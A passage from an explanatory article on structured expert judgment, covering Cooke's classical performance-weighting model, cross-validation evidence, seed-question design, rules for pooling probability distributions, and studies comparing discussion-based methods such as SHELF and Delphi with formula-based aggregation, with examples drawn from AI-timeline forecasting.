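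The cut-off excludes experts whose accuracy scores fall below it. To set it, the analyst tries each expert's accuracy score in turn as the cut-off, combines the distributions of the experts at or above it, and scores the result on the seed questions as if it came from another expert. The analyst keeps the cut-off whose combined distribution has the highest product of accuracy and information scores. Cooke proved that with a cut-off above zero, experts maximize their long-run expected score only by stating the quantiles they believe.

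Weighting experts this way often leaves most of a panel with no weight. In a study of how melting ice sheets would raise sea levels, only two of the ten experts received any. Hanea and Nane argue that experts with zero weight still contribute, since all the experts help set the range and those who keep weight often hold similar views. Some practitioners are still uneasy. Willy Aspinall, who has run many of these studies, prefers a cut-off low enough for everyone to get some weight. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, says that this approach doesn't really fit the theory but has worked well in practice.

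The promised incentive for honesty also applies only to a long series of answers. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the scheme gives experts a reason to be honest on each question. Cooke replied that rewarding single answers is a different goal from combining experts' answers accurately and informatively, and gave an example of two weather forecasters. Both forecast a 5% chance of rain on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the first, it rains on exactly the stated share of days. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above.

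The second forecaster gets the better Brier score (0.08 against 0.17), and someone free to reinterpret the forecasts might reasonably prefer that forecaster. But the 45% forecasts would badly mislead anyone who took them literally. Cooke wants distributions that people can take at face value, so the classical model scores the whole set of answers at once.

### How real experts score

The model's supporters have more data on real specialists than anyone else in the field. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, published the 45 studies completed by 2006, which had between 4 and 77 experts and between 5 and 55 seed questions each. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, added 33 newer studies, on subjects such as volcanoes, nitrogen in Chesapeake Bay and the spread of Asian carp in Lake Erie. These are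 better documented and more alike in design than the older ones. In Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, the newer collection had grown to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions in total.

About three quarters of those 530 experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.05, the conventional threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. Hanea and Nane found a similar share, 73%, among the 322 earlier experts. All of them answered questions from their own fields, so this agrees with the experiments in which knowing a subject did not make people well calibrated.

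The test is also lenient. In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, Cooke (2013) simulated experts whose 90% intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time. With ten seed questions, only 54% of them failed by scoring below 0.05. Three quarters of real experts fail, so many of them must be worse calibrated than the simulated ones.

In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best expert on a panel typically had an accuracy score 890,000 times higher than the worst. The best expert passed the 5% test in 26 of the studies, so most panels contain someone who is reasonably calibrated. The question is whether ten or so seed questions are enough to identify that person.

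Colson and Cooke found that, on the seed questions themselves, performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, typically by a factor of 3.4. The exception was a panel of four experts on children's health insurance in Nebraska. The procedure gave all the weight to one expert, whose accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the equal-weight combination.

Most of the gain from performance weighting is in informativeness. Hanea and Nane compared accuracy alone in 63 studies with at least ten seed questions. Performance weighting was clearly better in 51% and worse in 8%, with no clear difference in the rest. It improved the medians only slightly. Based on the ratios Cooke and colleagues report for the seed questions, the equal-weight median was about 13% further from the truth than the performance-weighted median.

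These comparisons are biased towards performance weights, because the analyst chooses the weights and the cut-off to do well on the questions used in the comparison. A fair test needs questions that the analyst did not use to choose them.

### Testing the weights on questions left out

The answers to the questions the experts were recruited for rarely become available, so researchers test the weighting on the seed questions instead. They set aside some of the seed questions, calculate the weights from the rest, and check how well the combined distribution predicts the answers to the questions they set aside.

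Clemen was the first to test performance weights by leaving out one seed question at a time. They beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally likely to win each study, performance weights would win at least 9 about one time in five. Lin and Cheng used the same method on 28 studies in 2008 and found performance weights significantly better, but they found no significant difference on 40 studies in 2009.

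Cooke argues that hiding one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and explains why using a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 80% and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so each gets half of the weight and the combined probability of heads is 50%. If the tester hides one of the tails, the remaining five heads and four tails favour the first expert by four to one, and the combination is scored on the hidden tail after giving tails a probability of only 32%. Likewise, when a head is hidden, the combination gives heads only 32%. Over all ten tosses, the combination gives the actual results about 1% of the probability that it would give them if the weights stayed equal.

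Leaving out a seed question tends to raise the weight of experts who answered it badly, and this happens as each question is left out in turn. The real model uses different weights, but Cooke found similar behaviour in simple artificial examples.

Other tests hold out several questions at once. In his reply to Clemen, Cooke took 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions and split the questions in half, using each half to predict the other. In *The effect of the number of seed variables on the performance*, Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) tried every possible split (1,022 for a study with ten seed questions). Colson and Cooke, and later Cooke and colleagues, settled on using 80% of the questions to set the weights and 20% to test them.

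| Test | Studies | How they split the seed questions | Performance weights ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | 14 | One hidden at a time | 9 of 14 |
| Cooke, 2008 reply | 13 | Two halves, each predicting the other | 20 of 26 runs |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | 62 | Every possible split | 45 of 62 |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | 80% to set weights, 20% to test | 26 of 33 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49 | 80% to set weights, 20% to test | 42 of 49 |

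The rows are not independent, because the 49 studies include the 33, and Eggstaff and colleagues divided some large studies into several. But performance weights did better in every row, and chance would rarely produce results like those in the last four.

Performance weighting has a smaller advantage on seed questions held out from the weighting. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the advantage fell from a factor of 3.4 on the questions used for weighting to 1.4 on the held-out ones. Among the 49 studies, the performance-weighted combinations had lower average statistical accuracy than the equal-weight ones (0.43 versus 0.54). They still scored higher overall because their distributions were about twice as informative, which according to Cooke and colleagues roughly means 90% intervals half as wide.

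Some panels did much worse than the average. In a study of surgery, the performance-weighted combination had a combined score less than half that of equal weights. In a study of errors by flight crews, its score was more than seven times that of equal weights. Colson and Cooke looked for features that would predict when performance weighting works. The number of experts made no detectable difference, nor did the number of seed questions within the 7 to 17 range of their data. The accuracy of the best expert mattered most.

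### How much a short test can show

Colson and Cooke's studies had 7 to 17 seed questions, so the tests with 80% and 20% splits left only one to three in the hidden part. Accuracy scores based on so few answers hardly separate good distributions from bad ones, while the information score is unaffected. A short test therefore tends to favour the narrower combined distribution.

In Cooke's simulations with five questions, a perfectly calibrated expert averages an accuracy score of 0.50, while an expert whose 90% intervals contain only 60% of the answers averages 0.23. If the second expert were twice as informative, their combined scores would be nearly equal, at about 0.50 and 0.46. With ten or more questions, narrow intervals can't make up for serious inaccuracy, but with only a few they almost can. The 42 wins out of 49 show that performance weights usually give narrower distributions without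 disastrous misses, but they are much weaker evidence that those distributions are calibrated.

Cooke's split-half test is better on this point, since each half contained at least eight questions. The performance-weighted combination had the higher accuracy score in 13 of the 26 runs and the lower one in 7, with 6 ties. On these longer tests, then, narrower distributions did not generally reduce accuracy. But there were only 13 studies, and the performance-weighted combination could do much worse. In one run from a study of wet deposition (particles that rain carries to the ground), it scored 0.0001 and the equal-weight combination scored 0.11.

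### Noise in the weights

With few seed questions, chance has a large effect on how much weight each expert gets. Cooke simulated one calibrated expert and one whose 90% intervals contain 60% of the answers. The overprecise expert got the higher accuracy score 24% of the time with five questions and 14% of the time with ten.

Weights in real studies also vary a lot with the choice of seed questions. Cooke recalculated the weights for a panel on how air currents spread radioactive material, leaving out each of its 23 seed questions in turn. One expert's weight ranged from 0.41 to 1 and another's from 0 to 0.59. Cooke and colleagues describe a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions. They calculated weights from every possible group of 13 questions, and eight experts received weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 1. They accept that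 their tests support the method in general, but not the particular weights from any one study.

Weights that change this much might mean that the experts don't differ in skill and that high scores are luck. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled each panel's answers. For each seed question, they randomly assigned the answers to imaginary experts, so that each one had a mixture of real people's answers. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 panels. If high scores were only luck, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones. Shuffling also spreads bad answers across the imaginary experts, so a panel with a few reliably good experts should look better before shuffling than after.

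The real panels' average accuracy score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, while chance alone would produce about two or three. Cooke and colleagues estimate that experts may be interchangeable in about one panel in five.

This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others across a set of seed questions. It does not establish Cooke and colleagues' further claim that equal weights perform worse, because real differences between experts don't help an organiser if a short test often picks the wrong person. The shuffling test also covers only the seed questions, so it cannot show that the experts who did better on them will do better on the target question.

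### The dispute with the critics

Clemen compared equal weighting to an index fund, a simple investment that stock market gurus rarely beat. In the best-known later criticism, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), the psychologists Bolger and Rowe argued that unequal weights are unlikely to help much, mainly because expertise is hard to measure reliably and validly. Cooke's reply, published under the same title in the same journal issue, objected that their evaluation had not used the public data on expert performance. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experiments could settle the matter.

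The criticism of the kind of data is fair, because the database comes from working studies in which analysts who favour the classical model chose the experts and the seed questions. Cooke also co-wrote most of the analyses that support the model. An experiment could use questions whose answers all become known, set the weights from a random selection of them and score the combinations on the rest. Including many test questions would also remove the problem with short tests.

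Cooke can fairly answer that critics have made mistakes. Lin and Cheng's scores differ widely from the published ones, and Cooke couldn't identify some of their studies in the database. He also reports that another group's program set the cut-off wrongly. According to Colson and Cooke, the program by Eggstaff and colleagues is the only one checked thoroughly against the model's standard software, and even that had a few errors, which they corrected. But the independent analysts who found weaker results worked on the same database, so better data would help both sides.

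A recent experiment with language models has some of the features that Bolger and Rowe asked for. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, treated several models as a panel and gave them multiple-choice exam questions. They set the weights using a random 20% of the questions in each subject and tested on the other 80%. They based the weights on the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the right answer, rather than on Cooke's accuracy and information scores.

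Weighting raised the share of right answers on the harder exam from 86.0% to 88.0% with three similar, strong models, and from 83.8% to 87.8% with seven models of mixed quality. The best single model got 88.0% alone, so weighting mostly limited the damage from weaker models. Weighting seems to help most when experts differ a lot, as data from human experts also suggest. But the seed and test questions came from the same exams, which is rarely possible with human experts and questions about the future.

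Performance weights usually give narrower distributions than equal weights, and these are about as useful or modestly better on seed questions held back from the weighting. An organiser can test both combinations before choosing. Colson and Cooke suggest that if performance weights score better than equal weights on the questions used to set them but worse on the held-back questions, equal weights may be the better choice for that study.

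### Choosing seed questions

The method assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target questions, so the main rule is that seeds should resemble the target as closely as possible. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable. An early experiment by Cooke, Mendel and Thijs (1988) found that performance on almanac questions did not predict how well people judged quantities in their own field.

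Hanea and Nane recommend seed questions on the same subject as the target question, with answers that will appear soon after the elicitation. Suppose the target is the percentage of unvaccinated children in Europe in 2030, and the experts meet in November 2019. If the World Health Organization will publish its figures for 2015 to 2018 in December, questions about those figures make ideal seeds, because the experts cannot look up the answers and the organisers will have them within weeks.

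If no such data are due, the organisers can use existing figures that the experts have not seen, such as confidential reports of Salmonella outbreaks. If the subject itself has no data, they can use data from a related subject, with past figures as the last resort. One panel had to judge how a parasite would affect an oyster species in which it had never been studied. The organisers asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and about a related parasite in the same species.

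Seed questions also have to use the same format as the target question, so an expert who will give quantiles for the target should give quantiles for the seeds. Hanea and Nane cite two studies that compared experts' skill at giving quantiles for single quantities with their skill at judging how those quantities depend on each other. Experts who were better at one tended to be worse at the other.

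A good seed question also makes the expert reason, not just remember. Cooke and colleagues describe an elicitation on foodborne illness run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. For one seed question, experts had to estimate how many of the 11,277 raw ground beef samples that inspectors tested in 2016 contained Salmonella. Few people would know the answer, which was 200, but a specialist can use what they know about contamination, testing and the beef industry to give a sensible range.

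Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane now suggest at least 15 for a workshop that lasts a day or more, if there are no more than 35 target questions. They say this figure comes from experience, not from research on how tired experts get. There are also statistical reasons to ask more seed questions, since the chi-square curve is a poor approximation with ten, and Cooke and colleagues found that real panels differed more clearly from shuffled ones when they had answered more.

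Writing seed questions takes a lot of work. Organisers usually need help from one or two specialists, who then can't serve on the panel because they know the answers. If the answers already exist, a facilitator should be with each expert, in person or by video, while they answer. Some organisers mix the seed questions in with the target questions, so that tiredness affects both equally and experts can't always tell which count towards their score.

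An organiser eliciting dates for future AI systems could follow the oyster example and use benchmark results due within months as seed questions. But a benchmark score next spring probably has much less in common with the state of AI in 2040 than two oyster parasites have with each other.

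## Combining experts' distributions by formula

As well as weighting the experts, an organiser needs a rule for combining their distributions into one. Cooke's studies use linear pools, which average the experts' probabilities. Other rules can produce a very different forecast from the same answers, even when every expert has equal weight.

### Five rules and two experts

Suppose that in 2020 two experts, Alma and Bo, forecast when AI would reach some milestone. Their distributions are bell curves centred on 2030 for Alma and 2050 for Bo, each with a standard deviation of 3 years. Each expert is therefore about 90% sure that the milestone will be reached within five years of their central date.

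The linear pool averages the experts' probabilities for each year. Alma gives a 95% chance that the milestone arrives by 2035 and Bo gives almost none, so the pool gives 48%. The pooled distribution has two humps, at 2030 and 2050. Its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their central dates, or 9 + 100 = 109, so its standard deviation is 10.4 years.

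Quantile averaging takes the mean of the experts' years at each probability level. The experts' 5% quantiles are 2025 and 2045, so the combined 5% quantile is 2035. Their medians average to 2040 and their 95% quantiles to 2045. The result is a single bell curve centred on 2040, with a standard deviation of 3 years.

The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the heights of the curves at each year (for two experts, the square root of the product) and rescales the result so that the total probability is 100%. With Alma and Bo it gives the same curve as quantile averaging. The two rules differ when one expert is more confident than the other. If Alma's standard deviation were 6 years, quantile averaging would still centre on 2040, but the logarithmic pool would centre on 2046, much closer to Bo's estimate. The logarithmic pool gives more influence to confident experts, which is a drawback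 if their confidence is misplaced.

The geometric mean of odds combines experts' probabilities for a single event. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 20% means odds of 0.25. For two experts, the organiser multiplies their odds, takes the square root and converts the result back to a probability. On a yes-or-no question, this is the same as the logarithmic pool. Applying it separately to each year gives a curve narrower than either expert's.

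| Rule | Standard deviation | Chance by 2035 | Chance between 2035 and 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 10.4 years | 48% | 5% |
| Quantile averaging | 3 years | 5% | 90% |
| Logarithmic pool | 3 years | 5% | 90% |
| Geometric mean of odds, year by year | 1.5 years | 0.2% | 99.5% |

The fifth rule, the median, takes the middle probability at each year, so it can differ from the average only when there are at least three experts. If a third expert gave a bell curve centred on 2036, also with a standard deviation of 3 years, the median would be that expert's curve. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that taking the median of the years gives the same result as taking the median of the probabilities.

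### Which combined curve to believe

Quantile averaging gives a 90% chance to the years from 2035 to 2045, while Alma and Bo each give those years 5%. If the milestone arrived in 2040, both would have missed by more than three standard deviations, which should happen to a calibrated forecaster about once in 1,200 attempts. The narrow curve is therefore a poor guide to when the milestone will arrive, unless both experts are badly wrong in opposite directions. It fairly describes the average expert, who picks 2040 and is sure of it to within five years. Anyone planning for the milestone should prefer the linear pool, which puts most of the probability around 2030 and around 2050 without favoring either.

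*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) shows that the spread of the quantile average also doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are. If Bo's curve moved to 2150, quantile averaging would give 2090 with the same standard deviation of 3 years, but the linear pool's standard deviation would grow to 60 years.

Whether the linear pool is better than quantile averaging depends on why the experts disagree. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, explain that the linear pool treats the forecasts as alternative futures, while quantile averaging treats them as noisy estimates of one correct distribution. If Alma expects existing methods to be enough and Bo thinks a new invention is needed, their disagreement reflects real uncertainty, which the combined forecast should keep. If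 they had instead fitted the same trend to slightly different data and got dates a year or two apart, quantile averaging would make sense.

Howerton and colleagues tested this on a simulated epidemic with four models of its spread, two assuming that immunity lasts and two that it wears off. For total cases in a year, the models with lasting immunity predicted 500 to 1,000, and those with waning immunity also gave a large probability to 1,500 to 2,000. Quantile averaging put its second peak between 1,000 and 1,500, a range unlikely under either assumption. The linear pool scored better in 84% of the simulated outcomes. For the size of the worst week, which hardly depends on waning, quantile averaging was slightly ahead, scoring better in 54% of outcomes. It scored better in 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates. The researchers chose the possible true scenarios,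 so these percentages illustrate the principle but do not predict how often each rule would score better in practice.

### Why a pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a linear pool, or weighted average, of two or more different, calibrated probability forecasts is always uncalibrated.

Suppose two analysts predict whether new products will succeed, and half of all products do. Each analyst runs a separate test that is right 80% of the time, and the tests' errors are unrelated. Each analyst says 80% after a positive result and 20% after a negative one, and both are calibrated. Of 100 products, 50 succeed, and both tests are positive for 32 of those and for 2 of the failures. So when both analysts say 80%, their average is 80%, but the product succeeds 94% of the time. The average is too low because it doesn't reflect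 the agreement between two separate pieces of evidence.

When calibrated experts give different distributions, the linear pool of those distributions is too wide. A calibrated forecaster's outcomes fall evenly across the forecast distributions. The pool averages the experts' probabilities, so an outcome at the 90% point of one expert's distribution and the 30% point of another's falls at the 60% point of their equally weighted pool. Averaging different numbers tends to pull them towards the middle, so outcomes land near the middle of the pool's distribution too often. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved this in *Combining Predictive Distributions* for any number of experts and any positive weights, so changing the weights cannot fix it.

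The widening is useful when the experts are overprecise. Outcomes then fall too often near the 0% and 100% points of each expert's distribution, and averaging moves them closer to the middle of the pooled distribution. Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why linear pools work well in practice. But the widening offsets the overprecision exactly only by luck. The pool may still be too narrow if overprecise experts disagree a little, and far too wide if they disagree a lot. If they all share a mistaken view, pooling hardly widens the distribution.

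### The rules on real panels

The linear pool has done better than quantile averaging on real panels. Cooke compared them on the 49 newer panels in his database. The equally weighted linear pool had a statistical accuracy below 0.05 on only two panels, while quantile averaging fell below 0.05 on 28 and below 0.001 on 15. Quantile averaging was more informative, with an average score of 1.03 against 0.49 for the linear pool. But its medians were typically 63% away from the true value, compared with 43% for the linear pool's, probably because one very large answer can shift an average of medians a lot.

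Quantile averaging lowered statistical accuracy much more on some panels than on others. On one panel of eight experts, the linear pool had a statistical accuracy of 0.70 and quantile averaging 0.45, both acceptable. On another panel, of six experts, the linear pool had 0.88 and quantile averaging 0.0000000002. Both panels included experts whose 90% intervals did not overlap, and Cooke found nothing the organisers could have used to predict which panel would have the larger drop. He recommends quantile averaging for interpolation, for example when experts have judged how widely a pollutant spreads 10 km and 20 km downwind and the analyst needs a figure for 15 km.

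In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) proved that the two rules give the same mean and that quantile averaging always gives the lower variance. They then tested both on American economists' forecasts of growth and inflation. Unlike in Cooke's results, quantile averaging did better, even when the linear pool was already too narrow. They attribute this to the shape of the averaged curve. The two sets of results may still be compatible. Economists who forecast inflation work from the same published figures, so much of their disagreement could be noise, while Cooke's panels often had experts whose intervals did not overlap. Forecasts of distant AI milestones are probably more like those of Cooke's panels.

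Organisers can also trim the linear pool by dropping the highest and lowest probabilities at each value and averaging the rest. This narrows a pool that one outlying expert has widened. When Howerton and colleagues added an outlying model to their epidemic simulation, trimming improved the linear pool's forecasts of the worst week in 69% of the simulated outcomes. Trimming everything except the middle gives the median. According to *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, the median is better calibrated than the linear pool when the experts are independent and well calibrated. When experts are overprecise and largely agree, organisers need to do the opposite, dropping the middle probabilities and keeping the outer ones.

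### Correcting a pool with past results

An analyst can correct a linear pool that is reliably too wide. Gneiting and Ranjan pass its cumulative probabilities through a beta distribution, a curve on the range from 0 to 1 with two adjustable parameters. Setting both parameters to 1 leaves the pool unchanged. Setting both to 2 narrows it, because a cumulative probability of 5% becomes 0.7% and one of 95% becomes 99.3%. Other settings can widen the distribution or shift it to one side.

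The method needs a record of past forecasts and outcomes to estimate its parameters, and no such record exists for AI milestones decades away. Gneiting and Ranjan demonstrated it on daily temperatures at Seattle's airport and on share returns, which supply a new outcome every day. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies it to forecasts of when something will happen, the form most AI questions take, but also estimates the parameters from training data. Even a long record may not be enough. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) points out that a correction estimated once fixes only the average error over the whole record, and proposes one that changes over time.

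### Extremising

For yes-or-no questions, the usual correction is extremising, which moves the averaged probability closer to 0% or 100%. In the product example, it would move the analysts' shared 80% towards 94%.

The justification is that experts usually share some background information, such as how often an event normally happens, and averaging counts it more than once. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, work out the right correction for several cases. In one of them, nobody knows how reliable a machine is, and every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely at first, which makes the starting probability of success 50%. Two experts each watch two different trials, and all four succeed. Each expert, having seen two successes, gives a 75% chance that the next trial will succeed. Someone who had seen all four would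 say 83%. The formula for this case gets there by taking 4/3 of the average forecast and subtracting 1/3 of the starting probability:

4/3 × 75% − 1/3 × 50% = 83%.

If both experts had watched the *same* two trials, the right answer would still be 75%, and extremising would overstate the evidence. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that when experts share enough information, the best forecast can even be less extreme than the average. Shared information is a serious problem for AI forecasts, because specialists read the same papers and benchmark results.

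The correction can also move the average in the wrong direction. Many methods push it away from 50%, but Lichtendahl and colleagues argue that it should move away from the base rate, the frequency everyone would assume without special information. It rains in Phoenix, Arizona, on about 10% of days. If several experts with separate evidence forecast a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, each has evidence that rain is more likely than usual. The combined forecast should be above 30%, but a method that pushes away from 50% would lower it.

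The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example where the base rate matters even more. Two experts with independent evidence both say 25%. If the base rate was 50%, each has found evidence against the event, and the combined probability is 10%. If the base rate was 10%, each has found evidence for it, and the combined probability is 50%. There is no agreed base rate for events such as an AI takeover, so an organiser who extremises has to assume one, explicitly or implicitly.

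Extremising has some general support. In the model in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), the combined forecast of forecasters who know different amounts needs extremising more often than not, although extremising is not guaranteed to improve it. Lichtendahl and colleagues also found that their formulas beat existing methods on large datasets about loan defaults and faulty used cars. Those forecasts came from statistical programs, with many known outcomes to learn from.

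### Probabilities close to zero

The choice of rule matters most when experts give very low probabilities. The first two rows below use Adamczewski's examples.

| First expert | Second expert | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.0001% | 5.00% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

The average is almost the same whether the second expert says 1% or one in a million. The geometric mean of odds keeps falling as that answer gets smaller, and a single answer of 0% makes the result zero whatever the other experts say. Adamczewski could not use it on the ESPAI survey because many respondents' fitted curves reach 0% or 100%. An organiser can replace zeros with a small number, but the result then depends heavily on that number. Replacing the second expert's 0% with 1% gives a combined answer of 3.2%, and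 replacing it with 0.1% gives 1.0%.

Supporters of the geometric mean say that a careful expert wouldn't give a probability as low as 0.1% without strong evidence, so the combined figure should reflect that evidence. A reader who replied to *Average probabilities, not log odds* gave the example of a lottery where nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at one in 10. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would make a ticket look like a bargain. Another reader simulated experts who all watch the same evidence build up but stop watching at different times. The geometric mean did better there, because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from the experts who had watched longest.

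The post itself argues that the geometric mean is wrong when the experts describe different possible worlds. Suppose one of two experts has the right theory, and nobody can tell which. One theory implies a 10% chance of disaster and the other 0.1%. In 2,000 such situations, each expert would be right about 1,000 times. There would be about 100 disasters in the cases where the first expert was right and one where the second was. That is 101 disasters, or 5.05%, which is the average of the two probabilities. The geometric mean of odds would predict about 21 disasters.

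The geometric mean of odds can also give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives every outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.4%. Rescaling the three figures fixes the total, but then the probability of the first outcome depends on whether the organiser also asked about the others.

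The better rule depends on why some experts give very low answers. The geometric mean makes sense if those experts know more, and the average makes sense if they hold a different theory or are careless about small numbers. There is reason to suspect carelessness, since Alpert and Raiffa's students did so badly with their most extreme quantiles. For the risk of human extinction from AI, where experts may well hold rival theories, the average is the safer basis for deciding how much to spend on prevention. But the average depends heavily on the highest answers. If nine experts say 0.1% and one says 10%, the average is 1.1%, almost all of it from the one high answer. An organiser who reports the average should also show the individual answers.

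### Guaranteeing a calibrated result

Averaging calibrated experts' forecasts does not give a calibrated forecast. In *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, Tang and Zhang (2026) show which combinations do when the experts judge many cases of the same kind. Their example is a hospital with years of records of its doctors' judgments.

Suppose three types of patient are equally common, and nobody knows how often each type has a certain disease. One doctor cannot tell types 1 and 2 apart, and gives both a 30% chance of the disease and type 3 a 70% chance. Another cannot tell types 2 and 3 apart, and gives both a 60% chance and type 1 a 10% chance. If both doctors are calibrated, the rates for types 1 and 3 must be 10% and 70%. The rates for types 1 and 2 must average 30%, so type 2's rate is 50%. A hospital that has both forecasts can then give each patient the right probability, although neither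 doctor could. A linear pool with equal weights would give types 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 20%, 45% and 65%.

With more types and more doctors, the records may not determine every rate. Tang and Zhang's algorithm then finds a calibrated combined forecaster that cannot be made more informative from the same records. The algorithm is fast if the forecaster may use chance, so that two patients of the same type can get different probabilities. If patients of the same type must get the same probability, even deciding whether the hospital can improve on quoting the overall disease rate is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large cases.

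The guarantee depends on the doctors being perfectly calibrated, and on the hospital knowing how common each type of patient is and what each doctor says about each type. An AI milestone arrives only once, so there are no such records, and most of the experts in Cooke's database were poorly calibrated.

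## Discussion compared with formula: the head-to-head studies

A formula uses only the numbers that experts submit, so averaging their distributions will not reveal that one expert has misread the question or knows of a result that another has never seen. In behavioural aggregation, experts instead exchange views and then either agree on one distribution or revise their own. Most procedures combine discussion with a formula, but they differ in how they produce the final distribution.

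### How the three procedures work

In Delphi the experts never meet. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) describes a common version. Each person privately enters a best estimate, a lower and an upper bound, and any comments. The software then shows everyone's estimates and comments anonymously, along with the mean, median and standard deviation. Each person answers again, and the organisers take the median of the new answers. Other versions have more rounds. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues) reports that Delphi's first users wanted it to end in consensus, but modern users often do not.

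In SHELF, the experts combine their judgments through discussion. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes the steps. A facilitator trains the experts on a practice problem, and the experts tell one another about their expertise, their evidence and any stake they have in the answer. Each expert then privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and quartiles, and the facilitator fits a curve to each expert's numbers. The group sees all the curves and discusses why they differ. Finally, the experts settle on one distribution, and the facilitator tells them what it implies, such as the chance of exceeding some value, so that they can adjust it.

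Experts with different theories may never agree on what they personally believe. SHELF facilitators therefore ask the group for the distribution that a rational impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion and seeing all the evidence. An expert who is sure that a milestone will come around 2030 can still accept that such an observer would give some probability to 2050. The group weighs the experts against one another as it talks, without a formula, and Hanea and colleagues object that nobody can verify or reproduce this weighing.

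In IDEA, experts investigate a question and give a private first estimate. A facilitator shows them everyone's estimates, and they discuss the differences in person, by email or on a website. They then estimate again in private, and the organisers aggregate these second estimates with a formula of their choice. IDEA does not seek consensus. Discussion is freer than in Delphi, so people may reveal which first estimate was theirs, but the second stays anonymous so that they can change their minds, or refuse to, without embarrassment. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) compared many formulas on three datasets and found that most performed similarly, and that most beat the plain average and the median. Panels have used IDEA on subjects ranging from coral reefs to AI in national security, a topic in *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues*.

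The classical model also allows some discussion, but only before anyone gives numbers. Hanea and Nane describe workshops in which the experts clear up ambiguous questions together and then answer them separately. Cooke wants experts to agree in advance on how to combine their answers, even if they don't agree with the result, and calls this "rational consensus".

### SHELF and the classical model on the same experts

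Few researchers have compared behavioural and mathematical aggregation, which Williams attributes to the practical demands of running each method. Experts also can no longer give independent answers once they have talked to each other, so Williams, Wilson and Wilson collected private answers before the discussion. Their experts were three consultants in neurology and neurophysiology who were helping to plan a trial of a new test for motor neurone disease.

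The three experts each answered ten seed questions alone, then answered the same questions together using SHELF. The researchers calculated two pools from the individual answers: an equally weighted linear pool and a pool with the classical model's weights. For each question, they set the classical model's weights using the other nine.

| | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score | Squared error of the median |
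|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | 0.64 | 34.9 | 18.8 |
| Classical model | 0.50 | 36.3 | 14.7 |
| Equal weights | 0.51 | 37.3 | 26.6 |
| Expert 3 | 0.29 | 40.2 | 24.7 |
| Expert 2 | 0.19 | 45.9 | 26.9 |
| Expert 1 | 0.18 | 48.5 | 2,939.8 |

Lower is better for the squared error and the logarithmic score, and higher for the quadratic score. The logarithmic and quadratic scores rate the whole distribution, mainly by how high its curve is at the true answer. SHELF did best on both, and the classical model had the most accurate medians. The SHELF distributions tended to be the narrowest of the three combinations, so on these questions the group's extra confidence did not hurt its scores overall.

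SHELF had an advantage, however, because the experts had already thought about the questions, so some of the improvement may have come from the second attempt and not from the discussion. The squared errors are in each question's own units, so one question with large numbers can dominate that column. On two of the ten questions, every expert and every combination overestimated the answer, and neither discussion nor averaging can correct a mistake that everyone shares.

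The group seems to have discounted its weakest member without any scoring. The group's errors correlated with those of Expert 2 (0.80) and Expert 3 (0.86), but not with those of Expert 1 (−0.14), to whom the classical model gave no weight. The group may have recognised that Expert 1 had weaker arguments, or two people who already tended to agree may have outvoted the third, but three experts are too few to tell.

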